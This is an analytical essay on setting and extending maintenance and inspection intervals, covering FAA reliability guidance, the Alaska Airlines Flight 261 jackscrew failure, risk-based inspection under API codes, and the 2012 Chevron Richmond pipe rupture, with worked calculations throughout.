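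The calculation is simpler for filters. If the dirtiest filter in the sample has used 55% of its capacity after 4,000 hours, it should have used about 83% after 6,000, provided dirt builds up steadily. The airline would have some margin at 6,000 hours but almost none at 7,000.

Hidden failures are harder to judge from a clean record. The FAA classes a failure as hidden if the function is in constant use but nothing indicates when it stops, or if the function stands idle until an emergency. A pilot can't report that a backup valve is stuck if no flight has needed it, so months without complaints are no evidence that the valve works.

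If such a valve fails at a rate r per flight hour and mechanics test it every T hours, the chance that it is out of action rises from zero just after a test to about r × T just before the next one. On average, it is out of action for a share of the time equal to

r × T / 2

as long as r × T is small. A valve that fails once per 100,000 hours and gets a test every 4,000 is out of action about 2% of the time. If the aircraft needs it once per million hours, it will need a dead valve about once per 50 million. With a test every 8,000 hours, that becomes about once per 25 million. Doubling the interval roughly doubles the risk even if the valve doesn't age at all, and the crew would notice no difference.

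The FAA gives no standard sample size and advises airlines not to rely on any one formula to choose one. That is reasonable for bearing wear, where a few measurements can be informative, but small samples prove very little about a valve that either opens or sticks. Even if 60 valves all work at the proposed interval, up to about 5% of such valves could still be stuck by then.

The insurance company's letters have the same problem. A customer who receives a wrong statement of cover may not discover the error until making a claim, perhaps years later, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence that the letters are correct.

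The FAA also wants the sampled aircraft to represent the fleet in age, use, climate, configuration and periods in storage, and suggests adding aircraft from the extremes to a random selection. An airline that looked only at its newest aircraft could justify an interval that is too long for its oldest.

### When few findings mean too much checking

Few findings at a scheduled airline check may mean that mechanics do the check too often, whereas few bad seals in a sampling scheme reflect well on the supplier. The FAA judges a maintenance task by comparing what mechanics find at the check with what goes wrong between checks.

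| Defects found at the check | Defects found between checks | Low impact on operations | High impact on operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Effective but not optimised | Ineffective |
| Many | Few | Effective and optimised | Ineffective |
| Few | Many | Needs more analysis | Ineffective |
| Many | Many | Effective but not optimised | Ineffective |

The best result is when mechanics find many defects at the check and few appear outside it, because this means they are catching problems in time. If they find few defects and little goes wrong in service, the part may not need checking so soon, and the airline can consider a longer interval. But if problems in service have a high impact on operations, the task isn't effective, even if the scheduled checks find few defects.

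This comparison partly protects airlines against careless inspection. If mechanics stopped looking properly, findings at the check would fall, but failures in service would rise and contradict the good record. The seal buyer has no service record to compare with its inspections unless it traces failed pumps back to its suppliers. The comparison doesn't protect against hidden failures, which the FAA notes don't usually affect operations. For a hidden function, few findings and few failures in service could mean that the part is excellent or that the mechanics test it badly.

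### Approval, follow-up and reversal

Before an airline changes an interval, it must summarize and analyze the data, and people with the authority to decide, usually a board, must approve the change. The FAA expects the airline to have a procedure for disagreements and to record each decision. It recommends discussing every change with the FAA's inspector beforehand, particularly significant ones, but most changes don't need the inspector's consent.

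A longer interval normally takes effect as soon as the airline approves it, but the airline first has to check parts with a fixed service life. Suppose an emergency battery has 20 months left when it passes its 18-month check. If the airline has just extended the interval to 24 months, the battery will expire four months before its next check.

After the change, the fleet moves to the longer interval gradually. Cohen and Poggio (1979), in *Estimating the Time Required to Transition Aircraft Fleets to New Scheduled*, argue that this slow transition gives managers time to monitor the fleet's condition and control the risk. Suppose 60 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, with their checks spread evenly, and the airline extends the interval from 6,000 to 8,000 hours. The first aircraft reaches 8,000 hours after eight months, and the last after two years and eight months. If checks on the first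 aircraft find problems, the airline can still act before the others reach 8,000 hours.

In the same example, an aircraft that was due for its check the day after the change now waits another 2,000 hours, so no aircraft has the check for the first eight months. Under the old interval, mechanics would have done about 20 checks in that time. An airline that wants to use the transition to monitor its fleet has to bring some aircraft in early, or inspect some at the longer interval before it changes the rest.

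The FAA expects airlines to keep monitoring the schedule, and suggests following up particular changes where the risk warrants it. If reliability falls, an airline can shorten the interval again. Depending on urgency, it may apply the shorter interval at once, phase it in, or wait until each aircraft's next check under the existing interval.

Under ISO's sampling rules, a rejected lot automatically ends reduced inspection. At an airline, an alert only triggers an investigation, which may end in a recommendation to do nothing. The guidance therefore has no general trigger for returning to shorter intervals, and only requires the airline to investigate and record the reasons for its decision.

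There is a good technical reason to leave this to judgement. If a part fails at random or soon after installation, checking or overhauling it more often may not help, and a new design or better training may be the right response. But the airline also sets its own standard of acceptable reliability to suit its operational and economic aims, although failures that directly affect safety are never acceptable. A lenient standard could delay the investigation, and a board that has just approved an extension may be slow to decide that it was a mistake. The FAA can challenge the decision, but by then some of the fleet may have flown beyond the old limit.

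## Alaska Airlines Flight 261: intervals extended without evidence

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 was flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to San Francisco when its horizontal stabilizer jammed. The stabilizer is the small wing at the tail, and pilots adjust its angle to keep the aircraft level. The crew flew on for more than two hours. When they tried again to free the stabilizer, the aircraft dived. They recovered, but about ten minutes later it dived again and crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard.

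The stabilizer's angle depends on a jackscrew, a steel screw about two feet long that turns inside a softer bronze nut. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in its official report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), that the nut's threads had lost about 90% of their thickness to wear before the rest sheared off, leaving nothing to hold the stabilizer in position.

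Mechanics greased the jackscrew to slow wear on the nut, and at longer intervals they measured that wear with an end-play check. End play is the gap between the threads of the screw and the nut. It is 0.003 to 0.010 inches in a new assembly, and airlines had to replace any assembly that measured more than 0.040 inches. The designers expected the nut to lose about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours.

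### How both intervals grew

Airlines group maintenance tasks into packages. At Alaska Airlines, A checks were light and frequent, C checks were heavy and done about once a year, and B checks came in between until the airline dropped them in 1988. The table shows how the two intervals changed after the airline began flying this type of aircraft, the MD-80 series.

| Date | Task | New interval | Flight hours | Justification |
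|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | End-play check | Every second C check | 5,000 | Original programme |
| March 1987 | Lubrication | Every B check | 500 | Shortened from 700; manufacturer advised 600 to 900 |
| July 1988 | Lubrication | Every eighth A check | 1,000 | None found |
| By July 1988 | End-play check | Every second C check, now 26 months | about 6,400 | None found |
| February 1991 | Lubrication | Every eighth A check | 1,200 | None found |
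| December 1994 | Lubrication | Every eighth A check | 1,600 | None found |
| April 1996 | End-play check | Every second C check, now 30 months | about 9,550 | C-check records of five aircraft |
| July 1996 | Lubrication | 8 months | about 2,550 | Manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours or 15 months |

The lubrication interval became five times as long in nine years, and the end-play interval nearly doubled in eleven. (The NTSB calls the second increase "almost 200 percent", but its own figures give 91%.)

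The last lubrication extension had the best support, since 2,550 hours was well within the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600, but that recommendation was itself weakly supported. In 1964, the designers of the DC-9, from which the MD-80 was developed, had specified lubrication every 300 to 350 hours. The industry group that settled on 3,600 hours did not consider the manufacturer's earlier advice of 600 to 900, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change. The FAA official who chaired the group testified that reliability data supported the longer interval. He also said that the group had moved lubrication as part of a larger C-check package, without analysing each task.

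### Why the extensions were worse together

One missed lubrication leaves the jackscrew without fresh grease for 1,000 hours if the interval is 500 hours, and for 5,100 hours if the interval is 2,550. The NTSB accepted that grease normally lasted the full eight months, because otherwise the whole fleet would have had badly worn nuts. The longer interval was therefore adequate if mechanics did the job properly every time, but it left much less margin for mistakes.

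The end-play check was the only scheduled measurement that could reveal such a mistake before the threads failed. In laboratory tests, unlubricated metal wore about ten times as fast as lubricated metal, which for the nut would mean 0.010 inches per 1,000 hours. The NTSB calculated that the threads would start to slide over each other at about 0.093 inches of wear. A nut that had just passed a check at 0.040 inches could therefore reach that point in roughly 5,300 hours. Checks at the original 5,000-hour interval would just have caught the wear in time, but checks at the manufacturer's 7,000-hour interval or the extended 9,550-hour interval would not.

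Standard practice for structural cracks is to schedule two inspections before the predicted failure, in case one misses the crack. By that standard, the end-play interval should have been no more than about 2,650 hours. After the accident, the FAA ordered an end-play check every 2,000 hours and lubrication every 650 hours.

The NTSB thought even a 2,000-hour interval between checks might be too long. On a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, blasting grit in the grease had worn a nut at 0.015 inches per 1,000 hours. If mechanics missed one check, the wear on such a nut could grow from 0.040 to about 0.10 inches before the next one.

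### Whole packages, and months instead of hours

The airline could lengthen either interval without changing the instruction for the task. Lubrication was due at "every eighth A check", so when the airline extended the interval between A checks from 125 hours to 150 and then to 200, the lubrication interval rose from 1,000 hours to 1,600. The end-play check stayed due at every second C check, so its interval also grew as the C checks moved further apart.

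To justify the 1996 C-check extension, the airline reviewed the faults that mechanics had written up during C checks on five aircraft from its fleet of about 40. The review identified two other lubrication tasks that should not be extended, and the airline put those on shorter intervals. But this method could identify only tasks with recorded faults. Mechanics didn't have to record end-play readings within the limit, so a nut with 0.039 inches of end play might not have appeared in the files.

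Five aircraft were also too few to reliably find a rare problem. The investigation found excessive jackscrew wear on three of the airline's 34 MD-80s. Even if all three had already been wearing too fast in 1996, a random sample of five from 34 would have included none of them about 61% of the time.

The NTSB objected that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the jackscrew's lack of significant maintenance history as enough reason to extend the interval between checks. The board said that a lack of history should not generally be enough to justify a longer interval for a critical task.

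The change from hours to months hid another increase, because threads wear with flying time and the airline was using its aircraft more. In 1988, a C-check interval of 13 months meant about 3,200 flight hours, or 246 a month. By 1996, the airline's aircraft were flying about 318 hours a month. Extending the end-play interval from 26 months to 30 therefore increased it by 15% in months and 49% in flight hours. At the 1996 rate, even the old 26-month interval allowed about 8,300 hours, so heavier use alone had taken it past the manufacturer's limit.

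The manufacturer recommended an end-play check every 7,000 hours (7,200 in the newer documents) or 30 months, whichever came first. Alaska Airlines was the only US carrier with no limit in hours. According to Boeing's *Submission to the National Transportation Safety Board* (2002), in 1988 the FAA had approved the airline's request to use calendar time alone.

### The 1997 measurement

The accident aircraft had its last end-play check in September 1997, after 17,699 flight hours. On 27 September, a mechanic and an inspector recorded 0.040 inches, exactly the limit, and the planned action was to replace the nut. The airline had no spare jackscrew in stock. In notes passed between shifts, staff wrote "PANIC" about ordering parts and doubted that the aircraft would leave on time, but the airline found no record that anyone had ordered a jackscrew.

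On 30 September, a lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the planned replacement and ordered a new measurement. This time the reading was 0.033 inches, repeated five times, and the aircraft returned to service on 2 October.

The lead mechanic argued that 0.040 was within the limit, so nobody should have reported a fault. The rule did allow the airline to keep the part at either reading. The inspector who had recommended replacement was thinking about the interval, and asked how much further the nut had to go, "especially if you got another two years before you're going to check it again".

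A simple calculation supports the inspector. Suppose the gap was 0.007 inches when the jackscrew was new, the figure the NTSB uses when the original is unknown. Even the lower reading then implies wear of about 0.0015 inches per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the gap would pass 0.040 inches after about 4,800 more hours, halfway to the next check. The airline could have seen that 9,550 hours was too long for this aircraft without foreseeing the lubrication failure.

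The second reading was also no more reliable than the first. The NTSB later found that end-play measurements could be off by as much as 0.030 inches in either direction, far more than the difference between the two results. The second team got the same reading five times, but a badly made or badly installed tool can produce the same error every time. In sampling, ISO prevents a similar problem by counting only a lot's first inspection.

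The next check was due in March 2000. The aircraft crashed two months earlier, nearly 9,000 flight hours after the last check. Under the manufacturer's limit, mechanics would have checked the nut again at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

### The dispute over grease and lubrication

In its submission to the investigation, Alaska Airlines said the parties agreed that the nut's threads had stripped, but not on why. The submission focused on the manufacturer's end-play procedure and Aeroshell 33, a grease that had replaced Mobilgrease 28 on the airline's MD-80 task cards by January 1998. McDonnell Douglas, which then made the aircraft, had given the airline a statement of "no technical objection" to the new grease, but warned that it could not yet verify the grease's performance and that the airline would have to watch for problems.

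The airline was right that the end-play procedure was poor, but an unreliable measurement is a reason to check more often. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, revised the procedure three times after the accident, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had validated the check and that its reliability was low. The airline also disputed the NTSB's view that mechanics had used a home-made tool in 1997, citing sworn testimony that the tool came from Douglas. The airline's own tools sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inches too low, but the NTSB could not establish whether this had affected the 1997 result.

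The evidence against the grease theory is stronger. The NTSB's grease tests, whose results were not yet available when the airline wrote its submission, ruled out Aeroshell 33 as a factor in the wear, and Boeing agreed. The task cards for the last three lubrications specified Aeroshell 33, but the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, noted that investigators found little of it on the jackscrew and none in the nut's grease fitting. If mechanics had pumped it into the nut three times, some should have remained.

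The NTSB instead blamed missing grease. Dried residue blocked the passage into the nut, and the working part of the screw had no effective lubrication. The mechanic responsible for the last lubrication, four months before the crash, said the job took about an hour, while Boeing estimated about 4.5 hours of labour. The mechanic didn't remember checking for grease coming out of the top of the nut, the sign that enough had gone in. The NTSB concluded that this lubrication, and probably others, had been missed or done badly.

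The airline's records nevertheless showed all of these lubrications as complete. One mechanic could do the work and sign for it, and no inspector had to check it. The records were therefore evidence only that mechanics had signed for the work, and only an end-play check could have shown whether the grease had reached the threads.

Boeing blamed the crash on long operation without adequate lubrication, combined with the airline's extended interval between end-play checks. It defended the jackscrew's design and noted that airlines using the 3,600-hour lubrication interval had not returned more worn jackscrews than other airlines. That is reasonable evidence that the longer interval can work when mechanics grease the screw properly, but it is little evidence of how much wear a missed lubrication would cause. Boeing also had an interest in defending its own recommendation.

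### What the NTSB concluded and recommended

The NTSB attributed the excessive wear to insufficient lubrication. It listed as contributing factors both interval extensions, the FAA's approval of each, and a design that had no protection if the threads failed. Board member John Goglia called the crash a "maintenance accident", and his three colleagues concurred. He noted that monitoring should increase with risk, while the airline had lengthened both intervals at the same time.

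The board found that the FAA's supervision had been deficient for at least several years. In 1998 the agency introduced a new oversight system that left its inspectors much less time for surveillance. The former lead inspector for the airline testified that "nobody was out there looking at the carrier". The FAA's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS*, a page of lessons from the accident, describes changing intervals to suit an airline's operations as normal industry practice and says nobody considered these extensions unusual. The same weaknesses could therefore have affected other airlines and other parts.

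In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, the board asked the agency to:

- review existing intervals for tasks that could affect critical parts, and change any that airlines or manufacturers had extended without adequate engineering justification;
- make sure that each interval takes account of the designers' assumptions, has technical data behind it, and leaves a margin for a missed or badly done task;
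- require airlines to submit data on each task before changing such an interval, and to get written approval from both the local FAA inspector and the agency's certification office;
- set an end-play interval that gives at least two chances to find excessive wear before it becomes dangerous;
- require airlines to track end-play readings for each aircraft and calculate the rate of wear.

Requiring prior approval would limit the freedom that reliability programmes give airlines, but only for critical parts. Tracking wear would be less of a burden, and in 1997 it would have let the lead mechanic consider the rate as well as the limit.

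### The missing requirement at each step

The airline extended the intervals through a formal process, with a review board, change forms and FAA approvals, but that process did not require the right evidence. Investigators found no supporting evidence for the lubrication extensions of 1988, 1991 and 1994. The 1988 extension doubled the interval in one step, though the airline could have tried a 1,000-hour interval on a few aircraft first. In 1996, it relied on the manufacturer's figure for lubrication and on general C-check records for the end-play check, so neither decision was based on an analysis of jackscrew wear.

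The switch to calendar time removed the limit on flight hours between checks, so checks became less frequent relative to use as the aircraft flew more. The grease change should then have started a new record, since experience with the old grease didn't show how long the new one would last. The NTSB suggested that the airline could have measured wear on a sample of aircraft, and perhaps shortened the lubrication interval, until it knew how the new grease performed.

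In 1997, the airline's task card had no return trigger and offered only two outcomes, replacing the jackscrew or waiting another 30 months. The manufacturer's overhaul manual had a better rule, under which airlines should check a worn jackscrew every 1,000 flight hours if it came back from overhaul with end play between 0.034 and 0.039 inches. But the rule didn't apply to the accident jackscrew, which had never been overhauled, and airlines had little reason to consult that manual. Even if the rule had applied, the second end play reading was 0.001 inches too low to trigger it.

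## Risk-based inspection in refineries and chemical plants

Refineries and chemical plants have long used the wear they measure to decide when to inspect next. Alaska Airlines also measured the wear on its jackscrews, but an aircraft that passed waited another 30 months whether the nut was almost new or almost worn out. Refineries and chemical plants measure how thick a steel wall is, estimate how fast it is thinning, and calculate when the next inspection is due. Many now use risk-based inspection (RBI), which also accounts for how much harm a leak would do and how good the earlier inspections were.

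### Half the remaining life

The older rule for pressure vessels comes from API 510, the American Petroleum Institute's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code* (2006). It allows a plant to wait for half the vessel's remaining life or ten years, whichever is sooner. SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies*, a summary of a later edition, gives the same limits. The code calculates remaining life, in years, as

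(actual thickness − required thickness) / corrosion rate

Suppose a vessel has a wall 10 mm thick, needs 6 mm to hold its pressure safely, and loses 0.2 mm a year. It has 4 / 0.2 = 20 years left, so the next inspection is due in ten. If it loses 0.4 mm a year, it has ten years left and the interval falls to five.

Halving the remaining life protects against underestimating the corrosion rate. If the rate doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 mm a year the day after an inspection, the wall would be at its 6 mm minimum at the next one. The ten-year limit adds more margin for vessels that corrode slowly. At 0.1 mm a year, the example vessel would have 40 years left, and its corrosion rate could quadruple without taking the wall below 6 mm before the next inspection.

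The table follows the vessel through a series of inspections, all of which confirm the expected 0.2 mm a year.

| Year | Wall thickness | Remaining life | Longest wait allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 mm | 20 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 8.0 mm | 10 years | 5 years |
| 15 | 7.0 mm | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 17.5 | 6.5 mm | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| 19.5 | 6.1 mm | 6 months | 6 months |

The intervals keep shrinking even though every result is as good as the plant could have hoped. Under ISO's sampling rules, ten good lots can lead to smaller samples, but a vessel's good record only supports the estimate of how fast it corrodes. The last two rows use an exception in the code. When a vessel has less than four years of life left, the plant may set the interval to the full remaining life, up to two years. This avoids frequent inspections just before the vessel is retired or repaired, but it also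 removes much of the margin. In year 17.5, if the corrosion rate rose by just over a quarter, the wall would fall below 6 mm before the next inspection.

The calculation also depends on which corrosion rate the inspector chooses. Suppose the wall was 13 mm thick 15 years ago, 12 mm five years ago and 10 mm now. The long-term rate is 0.2 mm a year, but the rate since the last reading is 0.4 mm a year. Under the code, the inspector must compare the two and, with a corrosion specialist, choose the one that best reflects current conditions. In this example, the next inspection is due in ten years at the long-term rate, or in five at the recent rate.

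The code has a return trigger for pressure-relief valves, which open if the pressure gets too high. A stuck valve is a hidden failure, so the plant has to test for it. Tests can normally be at most five years apart, or ten if the vessel's contents are clean and don't corrode metal. If a test finds a valve stuck or heavily fouled, the plant must shorten the interval unless a review shows that the valve will still work reliably at the current interval. By comparison, an airline's reliability alert only starts an investigation.

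### Adding the consequences of a leak

The half-life rule treats a drum of cooling water and a drum of propane alike if their walls are equally thick and corrode equally fast. In 1993 a group of companies, mostly US refiners, started a project with the American Petroleum Institute (API) to base inspection on risk instead. Kaley (2025), in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology*, recounts that the group thought personal computers were still too weak for a fully quantitative method. It settled for simplified estimates of how often equipment would fail and how a failure would affect safety, finances and the environment.

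The project led to two recommended practices, both now in their fourth editions. Inspectioneering Journal (2015) describes API RP 580 as "what to do at a minimum" and API RP 581 as "how to do it." The current API RP 580, *Elements of a Risk-Based Inspection Program* (American Petroleum Institute, 2025), includes an addendum from March 2025. The current API RP 581, *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (American Petroleum Institute, 2025), was published in January 2025. Fuji, Kobayashi and Tanaka (2025) compared it with the 2016 edition and report that the basic risk calculation is unchanged, but the parts on thinning and cracking are updated.

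The calculation multiplies two numbers:

risk at time t = probability of failure by time t × consequence of failure

The American Petroleum Institute's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016) explains that the probability of failure depends on the type of equipment and the kinds of damage that its contents, materials and operating conditions expose it to. The consequence depends on what would leak out. For most equipment, the consequence stays roughly constant while the probability grows as the wall thins, so the risk grows too. The plant sets a risk target and schedules an inspection before the risk reaches it.

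API 510 lets an RBI assessment override both the half-life limit and the ten-year limit, and sets no new maximum, so a vessel could go 15 or 20 years without an internal inspection. If the interval is longer than ten years, an engineer and an inspector must review and approve the assessment at least every ten years, and sooner if the process, the equipment or the consequences of a leak change. This review is useful protection against changed conditions, but it is less useful against unexpected corrosion because reviewing documents doesn't produce a new measurement.

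The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned the research organisation TWI to write a six-step procedure for justifying longer intervals. TWI's *Extending the Internal Examination Intervals for Pressure Vessels Using an RBI Approach* (2009) requires safeguards that allow the plant's operators to act if the expected conditions change, a condition that API's ten-year review only partly covers. For example, a refinery that justified a 15-year interval for low-sulphur crude could set a sulphur level above which the interval no longer applies.

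### How much credit a clean inspection earns

API RP 581 grades past inspections by how effective they were at finding the expected kind of damage, from highly effective to ineffective. It then uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each damage rate: it multiplies the starting probability by the chance of the observed result if that rate were the true one, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

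The following example uses invented probabilities. A vessel had an 11 mm wall when new and has been in service for five years. Engineers expected it to lose 0.2 mm a year, but some patches may be losing 0.4 or 0.8 mm. A thorough inspection scans most of the wall, while a poor one measures a few spots and can easily miss the patches. Both find the expected 10 mm everywhere they measure.

| Fastest corrosion, per year | Probability before inspection | Chance of a clean result, thorough / poor | Probability after thorough inspection | Probability after poor inspection |
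|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mm | 50% | 90% / 90% | 93% | 58% |
| 0.4 mm | 30% | 10% / 70% | 6% | 27% |
| 0.8 mm | 20% | 2% / 60% | 1% | 15% |

The thorough inspection nearly rules out fast corrosion, but the poor one hardly changes the estimate, because it would probably have been clean even if a patch were corroding at 0.8 mm a year. Matching the credit from one thorough inspection would take nine poor ones, all clean.

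Even then, each of the nine would have to measure different spots. If the inspector goes back to the same few places, a second clean result adds almost no information about the rest of the wall. Yet the *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code* recommends repeating measurements at the same places, because this gives a more accurate corrosion rate. Both kinds of measurement are useful, but a plant that only repeats old ones can get a precise rate for those places and miss a problem elsewhere in the wall.

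The next table turns these probabilities into inspection dates. A wall thinner than 6 mm counts as a failure, which overstates the risk because the required thickness includes a safety margin. If the fastest patch loses 0.2 mm a year, it will reach 6 mm in 20 years. At 0.4 mm a year, it is already down to 9 mm and will reach 6 mm in 7.5 years. At 0.8 mm a year, it is already down to 7 mm and will reach 6 mm in 15 months. The plant's risk target is an expected loss of $100,000.

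| Cost of a failure | Chance of failure allowed | Next inspection due, after thorough inspection | Next inspection due, after poor inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 50% | 20 years | 20 years |
| $1 million | 10% | 20 years | 15 months |
| $2 million | 5% | 7.5 years | 15 months |
| $20 million | 0.5% | 15 months | 15 months |

Under the half-life rule, all eight intervals would be ten years, because both inspections found 10 mm of wall and 0.2 mm of corrosion a year. RBI allows a longer interval where a leak would do little harm, and requires a much shorter one where the inspection was poor or a leak would do serious harm. For the most dangerous vessel, even the thorough inspection can't rule out the fastest corrosion rate with the confidence the plant needs.

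The method's weakness is that its answers depend on a list of possible rates and on someone's opinion of the inspection. If engineers leave a rate off the list, they give it a probability of zero, which no later calculation can raise. If a reading were unexpectedly thin, they would have to recognize that the list was wrong and rewrite it.

### How far assessors might disagree

HSE's *Risk Based Inspection* (2002) used case studies of onshore plants to evaluate how British companies were applying RBI soon after it became popular. It cites a 1999 survey of about 50 UK organisations, around half of which based their inspections on risk, using a wide range of systems. The survey counted methods, so it doesn't measure how much two teams would differ on the same vessel.

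In the worked example, the $2 million vessel is due for inspection in 7.5 years if the team grades the last inspection as thorough, but in 15 months if the team grades it as poor. Two teams could therefore agree on every measurement and still set intervals that differ by a factor of six. They could also disagree about the cost of a leak, for instance because one assumes that operators would close a valve within three minutes and the other assumes half an hour.

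A written method still relies on these judgements, but it records them, so a reviewer can see which assumption caused the disagreement. An earlier report for HSE (2001) includes an audit tool for this kind of review, and covers the risk calculation, the team's competence and the reliability of its inspection techniques. A plant's operator could also have two teams assess a few vessels independently before lengthening any intervals. If the teams' answers differ by a factor of six, the operator should use the shorter interval until it understands why.

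### The Chevron Richmond fire

On 6 August 2012, a pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and released a cloud of hot, flammable oil vapour that engulfed 19 employees. The vapour ignited about two minutes later. All 19 escaped, and six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment, mostly for breathing problems and similar complaints, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

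The pipe was part of the 4-sidecut line, which carried light gas oil from a crude oil distillation column. *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, found that a 52-inch-long piece had become extremely thin. Sulphur compounds in hot oil corrode steel, a process called sulfidation. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as carbon steel with more. The ruptured piece contained 0.01% silicon, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16% and had thinned much less.

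Chevron measured the 8-inch section of the line at 19 fixed points, none of them on the 52-inch piece that failed. Inspectors usually place these points on elbows and other fittings, because turbulent flow tends to wear them fastest. But silicon slows this type of corrosion, and fittings generally contain more of it than straight pipe, so Chevron had mostly been measuring the parts least likely to fail this way. In 2011 it added 12 points on straight pipe, but none was on the piece that failed.

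These readings were reasonably good evidence about general thinning of the whole line but close to worthless for low-silicon pipe, because the elbows would have given the same readings whether or not a straight piece next to them was about to fail. In Bayesian terms, a result that is equally likely in both cases should not change the estimated probability of failure, however often the inspector repeats it.

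Random selection would have done better. After the fire, a laboratory found less than 0.10% silicon in four of seven samples from the 8-inch section. If about half of the pieces were low in silicon, an inspector who chose seven at random would have had less than a 1% chance of missing all the low-silicon ones. Measuring those seven could have shown that parts of the line were corroding at very different rates and that Chevron needed to measure every piece, even if the thinnest one was not among them.

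In 2002 a Chevron inspector who had read a company study of corrosion asked contractors to measure the straight pipe on either side of an elbow, including the 52-inch piece. That piece had lost about a third of its original wall thickness of 0.322 inches. The finding went into a note in the inspection database, but not into the part that tracked corrosion, and nobody measured the piece again.

Inspectors could not have predicted the fire from that reading alone. The line dated from 1976, so the wall had lost an average of about 0.004 inches a year. At that rate, it would have taken another 25 years or so to reach 0.11 inches, API's default minimum for pipes of this size. Either the corrosion sped up after 2002, or the measurement missed a thinner spot. A second reading a few years later could have revealed faster corrosion, which is why inspectors following API 510 compare a vessel's recent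 and long-term corrosion rates. Chevron's corrosion manual warned that small increases in temperature or sulphur content could gradually make a slow corrosion rate dangerous.

### Recommendations that never reached the schedule

In September 2009, Chevron's metallurgists recommended measuring every piece of high-temperature carbon steel pipe at risk from this type of corrosion, and they ranked the lines by priority. The ranking was effectively risk-based. They put the 4-sidecut line, which later failed, in the highest priority group almost three years before the fire.

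The refinery could do most of this work only during a turnaround, a planned shutdown for maintenance every few years. A planning group chose the work for each turnaround using criteria fixed in advance. Staff proposed replacing the 8-inch pipe in the 2007 and 2011 turnarounds, but the group refused both times because measurements indicated that the pipe could run safely until 2016. It did not regard the metallurgists' programme as a valid reason to add work that failed its criteria.

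The planners had some reason to be strict. Measuring every piece meant removing the insulation to find each weld, which was slow and expensive, and a turnaround has room for only so many jobs. They were also weighing actual measurements against a general warning. But the measurements came from the wrong parts of the pipe, and only the inspection they refused could have produced better ones, so their criteria in effect required evidence of thinning before they would approve the inspection needed to find it.

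Chevron made two other decisions that reduced its chances of finding the thin piece. In 2007 the manager of the unit approved a full inspection of the line, but Chevron installed experimental sensors on only a small part of it, which did not include the 52-inch piece. When the sensors proved unreliable, nobody inspected the pipe by hand. In 2011 inspectors found parts of the adjoining 12-inch section so thin that the refinery had to replace much of it. The 8-inch section was made to the same steel specification and carried the same oil, but Chevron still judged its unmeasured parts fit for service.

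Chevron also lowered the 8-inch pipe's "alert thickness", the limit that would have prompted a closer look. The limit had been 0.14 inches, and measurements in 2011 indicated that the wall would fall below this before the 2016 turnaround. Engineers had calculated that one small component could carry its structural load with 0.036 inches of wall. Chevron applied this figure to the whole 8-inch section and reduced the alert thickness to 0.10 inches. The wall wasn't forecast to get that thin until after 2016. If Chevron had used API's default minimum of 0.11 inches, the pipe would have had less than ten years of predicted life, and the planning group should then have discussed replacing it.

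As NASA did with cracked turbine blades, engineers changed the limit when the results came close to failing it. A detailed calculation can justify replacing a cautious default, but this one covered only one small component. The Board criticised Chevron for having no formal review by several people before such changes.

No senior manager was responsible for carrying out the metallurgists' programme. Chevron tracked 26 safety indicators on an online dashboard and based managers' performance reviews partly on them, but the indicators did not include the status of expert recommendations. Staff who wanted the pipe replaced could have appealed informally to the unit's manager, but none did. In early 2012 a company specialist noticed that the refinery was not following the programme and told inspection and reliability staff, but not the managers who could have ordered the work.

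On the day of the fire, the pipe began to leak. The refinery had no protocol for deciding when to shut the unit down because of a leak, so it kept the unit running while firefighters stripped the insulation to find the source. Managers ordered a shutdown only after the leak had become much worse. Chevron later adopted a protocol that would require a shutdown for a similar leak, so it now has a return trigger for the most obvious sign that an inspection schedule has failed.

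### The Board's criticism and the industry's response

The Board blamed industry guidance as well as Chevron. API's guide to sulfidation corrosion, API RP 939-C, already warned that carbon steel pipe could appear sound until a low-silicon piece failed. But the guide neither required companies to measure every piece nor recommended replacing high-risk pipe with more resistant steel. The Board also found API's other documents inconsistent on the subject. Over 95% of the 144 US refineries dated from before 1985, when low-silicon pipe was still common, so many other plants could have the same problem. A pipe sample from Chevron's El Segundo refinery near Los Angeles had lost up to 60% of its wall thickness, according to the Board's *In Cooperation with Cal/OSHA, CSB Releases Technical Report on Corrosion Found in Chevron El Segundo Refinery Crude Unit Piping*.

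The Board preferred pipe made of steel with 9% chromium, which would have needed less inspection. This steel corrodes about nine times more slowly than carbon steel at the temperatures in this line, and its corrosion rate varies less from piece to piece, so a few measuring points would have been enough. In the Board's view, refineries should remove a hazard where they can, because inspection is one of the weaker ways to control it.

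California's workplace safety agency issued 25 citations and proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, and Chevron said it would appeal, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB says Chevron's Richmond refinery knew of problems before fire*. API has since revised some of the guidance the Board criticised. Inspectioneering's *API Strengthens Piping Inspection Standards with New Updates* (2024) reports new editions of the piping inspection code and the guide to inspecting pipe components, and says they will better protect workers and neighbouring communities. A new edition alone is weak evidence of better protection, since API RP 939-C had accurately described the danger three years before the fire.

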